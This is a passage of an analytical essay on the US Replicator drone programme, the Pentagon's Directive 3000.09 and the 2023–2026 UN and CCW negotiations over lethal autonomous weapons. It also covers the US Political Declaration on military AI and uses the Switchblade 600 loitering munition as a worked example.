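# The Replicator Initiative in international debates on lethal autonomous weapons, and China's reaction

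## The Replicator programme and the rules that applied to it

The Replicator Initiative was a US Department of Defense programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within two years to counter China's larger forces. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it on 28 August 2023. States had by then been arguing for almost a decade about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). UN talks use this term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but governments disagree about which weapons it covers. In autumn 2023, the UN General Assembly took up its first resolution on LAWS, later adopted as resolution 78/241, and the US government was collecting endorsements for its own non-binding Political Declaration on military AI. Replicator gave critics of American policy a specific programme to cite. But Hicks had been vague about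 what the Pentagon was buying and how much its own rules would let those machines do alone, and fair criticism depended on both.

### What Hicks announced

Hicks told an audience from the defence industry that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States would answer with "mass of our own". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, reported Hicks's target as "multiple thousands" of systems within 18 to 24 months, so the latest deadline was the end of August 2025. Hicks called the systems "attritable", Pentagon jargon meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them.

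After reporters pressed for detail, Hicks gave a second speech on 6 September. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she promised to ask for no new money in fiscal 2024 and to speed up existing projects instead of starting new ones. Most of her examples were unarmed: solar-powered vessels full of sensors, ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout, and satellites launched scores at a time. Flying systems would do "a range of missions". Klare noted that Hicks expected some of the machines to carry weapons, but she did not say how many or what would trigger them.

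According to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), the Pentagon announced Replicator's goal before choosing the systems, partly to stop the military services from weakening the idea. Hicks approved a first batch of systems in December 2023 and a second in the summer of 2024. The second relied heavily on software to let different kinds of drone communicate and work together under jamming. The programme cost about $1 billion over two years. Hicks wanted Beijing to know the intent and the timetable but not the details, and her team decided that some details would never become public. *Move Fast and Scale* is an insiders' history, and Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter and proposed the programme's name, so its praise needs discounting. It is still the fullest public account of who decided what and when.

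### What arrived, and what replaced it

The Pentagon probably missed its target. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number was classified but that the military seemed to have fielded hundreds of systems by August 2025, not thousands. Hicks and Sherman cite a former officer of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, who said that hundreds had been delivered by June 2025 and thousands more were on contract. Hicks and Sherman maintain that the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025 and say they do not know what happened after that.

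Responsible Statecraft, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that some systems proved unreliable, some were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, and some were only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could direct an attack by large numbers of different drones. This problem matters more to the debate over autonomy than the others do, because it is hardest for a person to approve every strike during a mass attack.

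In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the Replicator portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), a commentary in Defense One, describes this as the dissolution of Replicator. Officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'* (2025) insisted that the programme was continuing, with more attention to larger, longer-range attack drones. Both descriptions are fair, since the Pentagon dropped the name but continued the purchases. DAWG received about $226 million for fiscal 2026. The request for fiscal 2027, which Trimble puts at $54.6 billion in *Debrief*, is far larger than Replicator's original budget.

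The reorganisation continued in July 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, he announced a military command for them (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is still at the planning stage. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date by which it should begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), and a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress.

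### Directive 3000.09

Replicator's weapons came under Directive 3000.09, which sets the Pentagon's rules for autonomy in weapons and predates the programme. In January 2023, Hicks signed the version that was in force during Replicator's two years.

The rules classify weapons by what the human operator does, not by how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. It is "human-supervised" if an operator can watch it and halt an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Including groups allows some latitude, because an operator can select a column of vehicles without selecting each vehicle.

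For all of these, the main requirement of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must also test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Anyone who uses it remains bound by the law of war (international humanitarian law), including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

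Three of the department's most senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". While Replicator was getting started, the deputy secretary was Hicks, who had promised thousands of systems in two years. Nothing in the public record suggests that she used the waiver for Replicator. Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

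Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision and later advised Hicks on whether Replicator was technically feasible, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The "human judgment" it calls for does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, criticised the revision for repeating an ambiguous phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Many supporters of a treaty want the law to require "meaningful human control" instead, a phrase the United States rejects as vague.

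A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could endanger American and allied troops, particularly if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

### Did Replicator include autonomous weapons?

Hicks publicly gave an assurance that a human is always responsible for the use of force. This is a real commitment, but it is narrower than it sounds. For example, a commander could order fifty drones to destroy any landing craft they detect in a given stretch of water during the next hour. The commander would be responsible for the result, and the order would include the kind of limits on time and area that Directive 3000.09 requires, but nobody would approve the individual strikes. Hicks's assurance is consistent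 with both this attack and one in which an operator confirms every target, and it left open which of the two Replicator was for.

In March 2024 fourteen American civil society groups asked the Pentagon to renounce autonomous weapons altogether or, failing that, to state that Replicator would not use them. Their letter, published as Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program*, cited Hicks's reply when asked whether attritable autonomous systems meant weapons. She had said that the two were "not synonymous" and that the systems had many other uses. The groups pointed out that this did not exclude weapons. They argued that a machine in battle will meet conditions nobody programmed it for, that swarms are even less predictable, and that American ambiguity could by itself set off an arms race. Hicks's assurance did not resolve these concerns, since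 the groups considered such weapons unethical whether or not a human was "ultimately" responsible.

There was a military reason to refuse this seemingly modest request. If the United States had publicly promised that no Replicator weapon would ever choose its own target, Chinese planners would have known that they could blunt the armed part of the fleet by jamming its radio links. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was more open about where this led, telling The New York Times in November 2023 that such machines would eventually need to be able to take lethal action on their own, with humans overseeing how they were deployed. He was making a forecast about a class of weapon and cannot have been describing Replicator's purchases, because Hicks had not yet approved the first batch.

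*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, an analysis of Replicator for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that defending the island would require fully autonomous weapons, because drones there would have to fight with their communications cut. It also judges that such weapons are at least five years from being ready. If that is right, Replicator probably had not delivered many weapons by August 2025 that could hunt for targets by themselves over the Taiwan Strait. The groups' worry makes more sense if it was about what the programme was preparing.

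Official language has since become firmer. In a 2026 statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not require this, and it defines weapons that work without an operator in the loop and sets out how officials may approve them.

Some of the criticism attached to Replicator was aimed at American drone plans in general. Klare's article ends with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch objecting to "outsourcing killing to machines", but she said this to The New York Times on 27 August 2023, the day before Hicks's speech.

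### One weapon: the Switchblade 600

The Pentagon identified a few of the systems. In May 2024 it named the Switchblade 600, built by the American company AeroVironment, as part of the first batch. Soldiers launch this loitering munition from a tube, and it circles over an area until a target appears, then destroys itself by hitting it. AeroVironment advertises a flight time of more than 40 minutes, a range of over 40 kilometres and a warhead designed to destroy armoured vehicles.

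According to the company, the operator sends the weapon to an area and watches the picture from its daylight and infrared cameras on a tablet. The operator, not the drone, decides what is a target and marks it on the screen. Onboard software then tracks the target and steers the weapon into it. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target, the operator can call off the attack, and the drone climbs away and can make another attempt. Calling off an attack requires a working radio link, so under jamming the operator might be unable to stop a strike already under way, although a person would still have chosen its target.

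Used like this, the Switchblade 600 is a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It needs testing and understandable controls, but no senior review, as long as it has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself. The drone already carries cameras, tracking software and a warhead, so an update that let it recognise a tank and attack it unprompted would change little that an observer could see. Under the directive, however, the updated drone would count as a new autonomous weapon and require approval before development and again before fielding.

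Two months after the fourteen groups asked their question, the choice of the Switchblade partly answered it. Replicator included weapons, and in at least one of them a human picked the target. The rest of the list was mostly secret, so the Switchblade cannot be assumed to be typical of it.

### Geneva and New York

States discuss rules for such weapons in two UN forums, and each forum's way of making decisions largely determines what it can produce. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which meets in Geneva, is a treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, but the parties could turn an agreed text into binding law for the states that accept it. The General Assembly's First Committee in New York, which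 deals with disarmament, decides by majority vote. No state has a veto, so a large majority can publicly outvote a reluctant military power, but the resulting resolutions do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

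## Replicator in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

Replicator is hard to find by name in the UN talks. The clearest link between the two is a New York Times article, *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits* (Lipton, 2023). Its account of the UN debate described Hicks's plan as evidence that the Pentagon was preparing to deploy autonomous weapons on a large scale. Lipton quoted Hicks's promise of "multiple thousands" of systems but did not use the word Replicator.

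Governments had an early opportunity to raise Replicator on 1 November 2023, nine weeks after Hicks's speech, when the First Committee voted on the first resolution on LAWS. In the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), Russia, Iran and the United States comment on the draft before the vote without mentioning Replicator. Russia's silence is less surprising given that its delegate was arguing that such weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, which would have made it awkward to attack an American plan to build them.

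The following spring, governments and campaigners sent the UN Secretary-General their views in writing. The United States described Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration at length but left out Replicator. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, did not name the programme either. Its *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) warned about swarms and cited an earlier report by Klare, who had since written about Replicator in detail. The name is also absent from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), though by then the Pentagon had stopped using it.

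These are a few documents from a very large record, and a delegate or campaigner may well have named Replicator elsewhere. But if the programme had been a major grievance, it would probably have come up in at least one of these documents. The fourteen American groups that challenged it by name wrote to the Pentagon, not the UN.

### Resolution 78/241 and its successors

Austria led the campaign for the 2023 resolution. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023), its partners included Germany, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the text of resolution 78/241, stresses the "urgent need" to address the problem and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on it, including on the role of humans in the use of force. It also puts the subject on the following year's agenda. The resolution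 does not define or restrict autonomous weapons. Its preamble expresses concern about an arms race but also acknowledges that new technologies could help to protect civilians.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Its delegate had told the First Committee that the Secretary-General's report could help the GGE in Geneva, but that Washington opposed any parallel process and thought it was too early to negotiate a treaty. Voting yes required little compromise from the United States because, as Lipton reported, Austria's chief negotiator, Alexander Kmentt, had agreed to leave the detailed work in Geneva in deference to the major powers. Russia still voted no because it saw the resolution as an attempt to undermine the GGE. It also opposed any binding instrument or moratorium.

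The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the report that resulted from the resolution, shows that governments had not agreed on a definition of the weapons or on whether they needed one before negotiating. Many wanted humans to keep control over the use of force. This meant, among other things, knowing enough about the weapon and its surroundings, limiting its targets, area and time of operation, and being able to interrupt it. Others thought that no single standard of control could suit every weapon, which is also the American view.

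The General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States was not among the three opponents. In November 2025 the First Committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and did so again on 29 October 2026, when the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports a vote of 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The other opponents were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

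The United States did reverse its position, but comparing its first vote with its last exaggerates the change. In 2023 it voted for a consultation, whereas the 2026 vote was on a call for negotiations, which the United States had already said in 2023 that it did not want.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

Many treaty supporters object mainly to removing people from individual decisions to kill. Egypt told the First Committee that algorithms should never have full control over such decisions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Other objections are practical. The critics in Lipton's article expected machines to misidentify targets and behave unpredictably, and thought governments might use force more readily if they were not immediately risking their own soldiers.

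The Arms Control Association was more worried about nuclear war. It warned that if a swarm could find a country's mobile missile launchers or submarines, that country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and put its nuclear weapons on higher alert, making accidental use more likely. The association wanted binding law to prohibit fully autonomous weapons that operate without continuous human supervision, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. Of all the objections, the nuclear one fits Replicator best, because it depends on large numbers of machines and Hicks was promising thousands of them to counter a nuclear-armed state. But there is no public evidence that Replicator bought any swarms to find nuclear forces.

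The United States replied that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons, because it applies to all weapons and its duties fall on the people who use them. Militaries have for decades used systems that select and engage targets, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The United States also argued that autonomy could spare civilians, since better sensors might identify targets more accurately and a force with more information could wait longer before firing. It feared that new restrictions would hold back precise weapons and leave armies using cruder ones.

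They also argued that "control" was the wrong thing to require, because an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. This is a good argument against any treaty that would accept such approval as sufficient, but it does not show that removing the operator would be better.

The Phalanx is a weak precedent for the armed drones that worry treaty supporters. It defends a ship by firing at incoming missiles, usually with few civilians nearby that it could mistake for a target. A loitering munition searching a road for military vehicles has to distinguish them from civilian traffic, which is much harder. Several states told the Secretary-General that some air and missile defence systems should not count as LAWS, partly because they are defensive and their software follows fixed rules. An agreement could therefore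 exempt the Phalanx and still restrict loitering munitions.

Both sides accept that existing law applies. They disagree over whether its general duties are specific enough when commanders authorise an attack without knowing exactly what the machine will hit. The United States would first spell out how those duties apply, then see whether any gap remains. Treaty supporters expect the weapons to spread before that work is finished. Kmentt accepted that governments break treaties, but pointed out that people still commit murder and nobody takes this as a reason to have no law against it.

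### What the experts in Geneva agreed

In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the mandate. The Netherlands chaired the group and drafted a "rolling text", which it revised from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later 76 states wanted to negotiate. Human Rights Watch noted that 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

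American diplomats had objected to stronger language from the start. In May 2023 Joshua Dorosin, the State Department's chief international agreements officer, told other negotiators that his delegation would find it very difficult to accept the word "must". Lipton reported that Dorosin also repeatedly opposed "meaningful human control" as too vague. The delegation preferred "within a responsible human chain of command", which is not obviously clearer and allows more. Under that wording, for example, an officer could order fifty drones to attack any landing craft they find.

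The United States had itself used "must" in Geneva, where it and six allies proposed draft articles stating that autonomous weapons "must not be designed to" target civilians. The Americans seem to have accepted the word where it restated existing law and resisted it where it might create a new duty.

The GGE's last session, in September 2026, nearly failed. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that most countries supported the draft but that the United States and Russia were proposing late changes and deletions. The United States, Russia, India and Turkey preferred something closer to guidelines. The United States formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was still trying to reach an agreement.

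The group adopted a report in the early hours of 5 September. In it the parties affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and they kept restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch found that the final version had lost its references to:

- the design and development of weapons
- international law other than humanitarian law
- ethical considerations
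- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post story summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) adds, from the same story, that American and Russian negotiators spent about 15 hours amending the text behind closed doors, with around ten lawyers on each team, and that smaller delegations could not keep up.

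Some of these deletions look strange next to the Pentagon's own rules, which cover design and testing. The United States probably had no objection to reliable weapons but did not want other countries to turn its internal policy into an international duty, because it can rewrite only the policy. It was rewriting that policy at the time and had not published the new version by the end of September.

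### Would the Switchblade 600 count?

The 2026 report includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which Human Rights Watch counted among the report's positive elements. In 2024 some states drew on a working definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross that is close to the Pentagon's but refers to what a weapon is designed to do.

Under that standard, as under Directive 3000.09, the Switchblade 600 as advertised is not an autonomous weapon, but a version updated to attack tanks unprompted would be. The updated drone would arguably remain one even if commanders ordered their crews never to use the new mode, because the order would not change the drone's design.

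A third version, in which the software finds the tank and the operator only has to confirm it, is harder to classify. Under Directive 3000.09 this would probably still be a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. But several states told the Secretary-General that nominal human input was not sufficient. If operators were confirming every suggestion within a second, those states could reasonably treat the drone as autonomous. This American example of pressing a button by reflex is a problem for the Pentagon's categories as well as for "meaningful human control".

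The requirement for human review of targets would have ruled out unprompted attacks by the updated drone but allowed the version that needs human confirmation, provided the review was genuine. Without this requirement, a government could argue that a commander who limits the area and duration of an attack has exercised enough control and judgment. The loss of "design and development" also matters, because the dangerous change to a Switchblade would happen in its software, months or years before launch.

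None of this would have stopped the Pentagon from buying the Switchblade, the only Replicator munition examined here, because the weapon as advertised already met the limits that treaty supporters wanted. Jamming raises one doubt, since it could prevent an operator from interrupting the weapon, and some governments consider that ability part of human control.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

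The decision on whether to negotiate passed to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador chairing one of its committees, had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The CCW uses protocols to make binding rules about particular types of weapon. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

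*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold is openly sympathetic to a treaty, but describes the changes in wording specifically enough for readers who don't share that view to follow them. A clear majority backed the plan for a protocol early in the week. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

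At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold thinks treaty supporters will now have to look outside the CCW. That may be right, since any party can still block the result. But the decision made some progress, because the mandate is now to produce an instrument rather than to formulate elements of one. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the decision as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, though it remains open whether they will be binding.

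### Did Replicator harden the American position?

The United States had taken its position in these talks before Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023. It set out its case against "control" in a working paper in 2018. It opposed a treaty in 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. In October 2022 it joined about 70 countries in a statement calling for "appropriate rules", which softened its tone more than it changed its policy. The Arms Control Association's report on the statement noted that the United States and Russia had resisted binding rules in Geneva and preferred a code of conduct. Dorosin complained about the word "must" in May 2023, three months before the Replicator announcement.

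The United States also did not become more obstructive immediately after the announcement. It voted for resolution 78/241 that autumn and accepted the GGE's new mandate. In its 2024 submission, it described that mandate as pointing towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", but repeated its position from before Replicator that the time was not right to negotiate a binding one.

The United States first voted against a LAWS resolution in November 2025, ten months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In September 2026, a senior diplomat in Geneva told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. By then the Pentagon had retired the Replicator name. The change of administration is a more obvious explanation for the hardening than Replicator, although the timing alone does not prove it.

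A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Replicator was an early step towards the much larger purchases that the Pentagon now plans. A government preparing to spend so heavily on autonomous warfare has more to lose from strict rules, and this may have made American negotiators less willing to compromise in 2026. However, none of the diplomats quoted in these accounts gave this as a reason. A more flexible United States would also not have been enough to secure a mandate for treaty negotiations in November, because Russia could block one alone.

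## The US Political Declaration on military AI

The US State Department released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines, at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, six months before Hicks announced Replicator. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration applies to all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the text, so their commentary is a good guide to what the US government meant but not a neutral assessment.

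The summit was the first on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands started the series to widen the discussion beyond LAWS and bring in companies and researchers. The Declaration was a separate American document, and at first no other country publicly supported it. The State Department had announced no endorsers as of 30 October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law.

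Two days later, on the day of the First Committee's vote on LAWS, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that about 30 other countries had endorsed a revised text. By January 2024 it had 51 endorsers, including the United States. The other 50 publicly endorsed it after Hicks had announced Replicator, so the programme evidently did not deter them.

### What changed between the two texts

The February version had twelve points (reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems, *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*). The November version has ten measures and a separate list of commitments. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) attributes most of the differences to negotiation over individual words. Depp regrets the loss of a passage on nuclear weapons but considers the other changes either improvements or very minor. However, some of those other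 changes matter for armed drones.

The revised declaration kept the measures on legal review, senior oversight and testing, with small changes. States should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI within international law, where the February text had "effective steps". Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Testing should be rigorous and continue throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should check that it has not lost critical safety features.

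The measure on training became stronger and now mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. American diplomats had also raised this problem in Geneva.

Other changes loosened the text. The February version called on states to design their systems so that they could disengage or deactivate any that behaved in unintended ways. The November version lists this only as an example of an "appropriate safeguard", so a government can choose a different one. It also replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, with "appropriate care", and mentions judgment only in connection with training. The international text therefore lacked the standard that the United States was promoting as an alternative to "meaningful human control".

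The nuclear passage had asked states to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had already made this promise in 2022, as SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) recounts. According to Depp, many of the countries considering the Declaration did not want to seem to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. The second REAIM summit included the idea in its final document in September 2024, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. China did not sign that document, but on 16 November it joined the United States in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly later noted this affirmation in a resolution. These nuclear commitments did not affect Replicator, whose drones were conventional.

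### What "non-binding" means in practice

Steene and Jenks state that the Declaration creates no new obligations under international law. A government that ignores it breaks a political promise and might face criticism from other endorsers, but no court or inspector has any role. Endorsing states promise to implement the measures, keep discussing them and "release appropriate information" about what they have done. The text sets no deadline or format for this, and each government decides what is appropriate. The transparency measure concerns only what a country's own defence personnel can inspect, so it doesn't help outsiders either.

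Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a March 2024 meeting with participants from 60 countries. The Declaration had 54 endorsers by then, and they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The groups were forums for sharing advice and had no role in checking compliance.

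Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, defends the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that makes accidents and misunderstandings less likely by letting rivals know more about each other's forces. Kahn compares it to Cold War agreements such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which required advance notice of major troop movements. The comparison is generous, because other governments could see if a state broke its word by moving an army without notice, but they could not make a similar check on Replicator. Most of the list of weapons was secret, and the Declaration did not require the Pentagon to publish it. Kahn acknowledges that states still needed a way to measure progress.

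### How US officials connected the Declaration to Replicator

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had presented the revised Directive 3000.09, drew the clearest link between the Declaration and Replicator. Speaking in January 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he called the Declaration a clear demonstration of a "through line" in America's commitment to responsible behaviour (CSIS, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, 2024). He said the same commitment was visible in the directive and "in initiatives like Replicator". He did not explain what was especially responsible about Replicator, which he had described earlier in the conversation mostly in terms of speed and scale.

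Hicks made a similar case in October 2024, when almost 60 states had endorsed the Declaration. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon had to adopt AI "not just rapidly, but also responsibly", and that American values "set us apart from our strategic competitors". This account of her speech does not mention Replicator, the best-known example of what she meant by "rapidly", so it is weaker evidence of a link than Horowitz's remarks.

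The argument behind both speeches predates Replicator. At the summit in The Hague, Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, had called the American approach "responsible speed". Horowitz gave the best reason to believe in it. A weapon that behaves unpredictably is no use to a commander, so the Pentagon has a stronger interest than anyone in making sure its weapons work. It can also share what it learns about testing and training with countries that have less experience.

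This argument is persuasive about reliability, although wanting reliable weapons does not guarantee having them by a deadline, and some of Replicator's systems reportedly fell short. It is less persuasive about who should decide to kill. A drone could pass every test and still attack people no human had selected, which is what many treaty supporters object to. The Declaration does not limit how many autonomous weapons a country builds or how quickly, so the United States was not being hypocritical in promoting it while building Replicator. Critics saw the lack of such limits as the problem with the Declaration.

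### Does the Declaration undermine a treaty?

An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, said of the Declaration that no government had taken such a regressive position for years, and called it an attempt to "radically undermine" work towards a treaty. These remarks came before Hicks announced Replicator, but the programme made the worry behind them more concrete. A government that wants to build autonomous weapons can answer demands for a ban by pointing to voluntary rules it already follows. The United States did something like this in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General.

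Supporters reply that modest rules can win over governments that would refuse a treaty, and that shared practices may later make binding law easier to agree on. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, a press report from November 2023, Kahn called the Declaration "incredibly significant" and thought it could be a practical path towards a binding agreement.

The list of endorsers gives this reply some support. It includes Türkiye (U.S. State Department, 2023), which was among the countries that preferred something closer to guidelines in Geneva in 2026. But Russia had not endorsed the Declaration by January 2024 and India had not by March, and both resisted binding rules. By October 2026, the United States itself was voting against negotiations toward binding law.

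There is little evidence that the Declaration drew countries away from a treaty. Austria led the campaign for the UN resolution and also agreed to help chair the Declaration's working groups, so it evidently saw no conflict between them. Support for negotiations also kept growing. The Declaration may have made it easier for US diplomats to oppose a treaty by giving them an alternative to offer, but they had been doing so for years before it existed.

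### The Switchblade 600 under the Declaration

Most of the measures come from the Pentagon's own policies, so they would change little for a weapon the Pentagon was already buying. The table shows how each measure would apply to the Switchblade 600 as its maker advertises it, with an operator choosing the target.

| Measure | What it would mean for the Switchblade 600 | Existing Pentagon policy |
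|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principles | Nothing specific to this weapon | AI ethics principles of 2020 |
| Legal review | Lawyers check that troops can use it lawfully | Legal requirement for all weapons |
| Senior oversight | Senior officials oversee it, if it counts as "high-consequence" | Directive 3000.09 exempts it from senior review |
| Minimise unintended bias | Engineers check whether its software tracks some targets worse than others | AI ethics principles |
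| Appropriate care | Developers and crews take care and follow the law of war | Law of war programme and responsible AI strategy |
| Transparency and auditing | Pentagon staff can examine the data and methods behind its software | AI ethics principles |
| Training | Crews learn when the tracking is likely to fail | Directive 3000.09 |
| Well-defined uses | The Pentagon specifies what it is for, such as destroying armoured vehicles | AI ethics principles |
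| Testing | Tests continue throughout its life, including after software updates | Directive 3000.09 |
| Safeguards against failure | The operator can call off an attack, or the weapon has another safeguard | Directive 3000.09 |

Only the measure on senior oversight might go beyond existing policy. A missile that can destroy a tank, or a car that its operator has mistaken for a tank, could reasonably count as high-consequence, and the Declaration has no exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. But Steene and Jenks give the directive's reviews, which apply "with specified exceptions", as an example of the oversight that the measure calls for, which would mean that the Pentagon had nothing more to do.

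If an update let a Switchblade attack tanks unprompted, the directive's senior review would be stricter than the Declaration, which does not specify who must oversee the weapon or what they must check. If the software found the tank and the operator only had to confirm it, the Declaration's training measure would be the most relevant, because it is meant to discourage people from approving targets by reflex. That measure does not set a minimum decision time or limit how many targets one operator may approve.

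The November 2023 revision of the text matters when a drone is jammed. An operator who loses the radio link cannot call off the attack. Unless the drone could break off by itself, this would have been hard to reconcile with the February version's requirement to build in an ability to disengage. The final version allows other safeguards, although the directive's own rule on breaking off an attack still applies.

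The Declaration could matter more for a country that buys similar drones and has no policy of its own. It could also have mattered in Washington if the Pentagon had weakened its directive. Critics could then have held the government to its promise to almost 60 other states, provided the administration still cared about that promise.

### Who signed what

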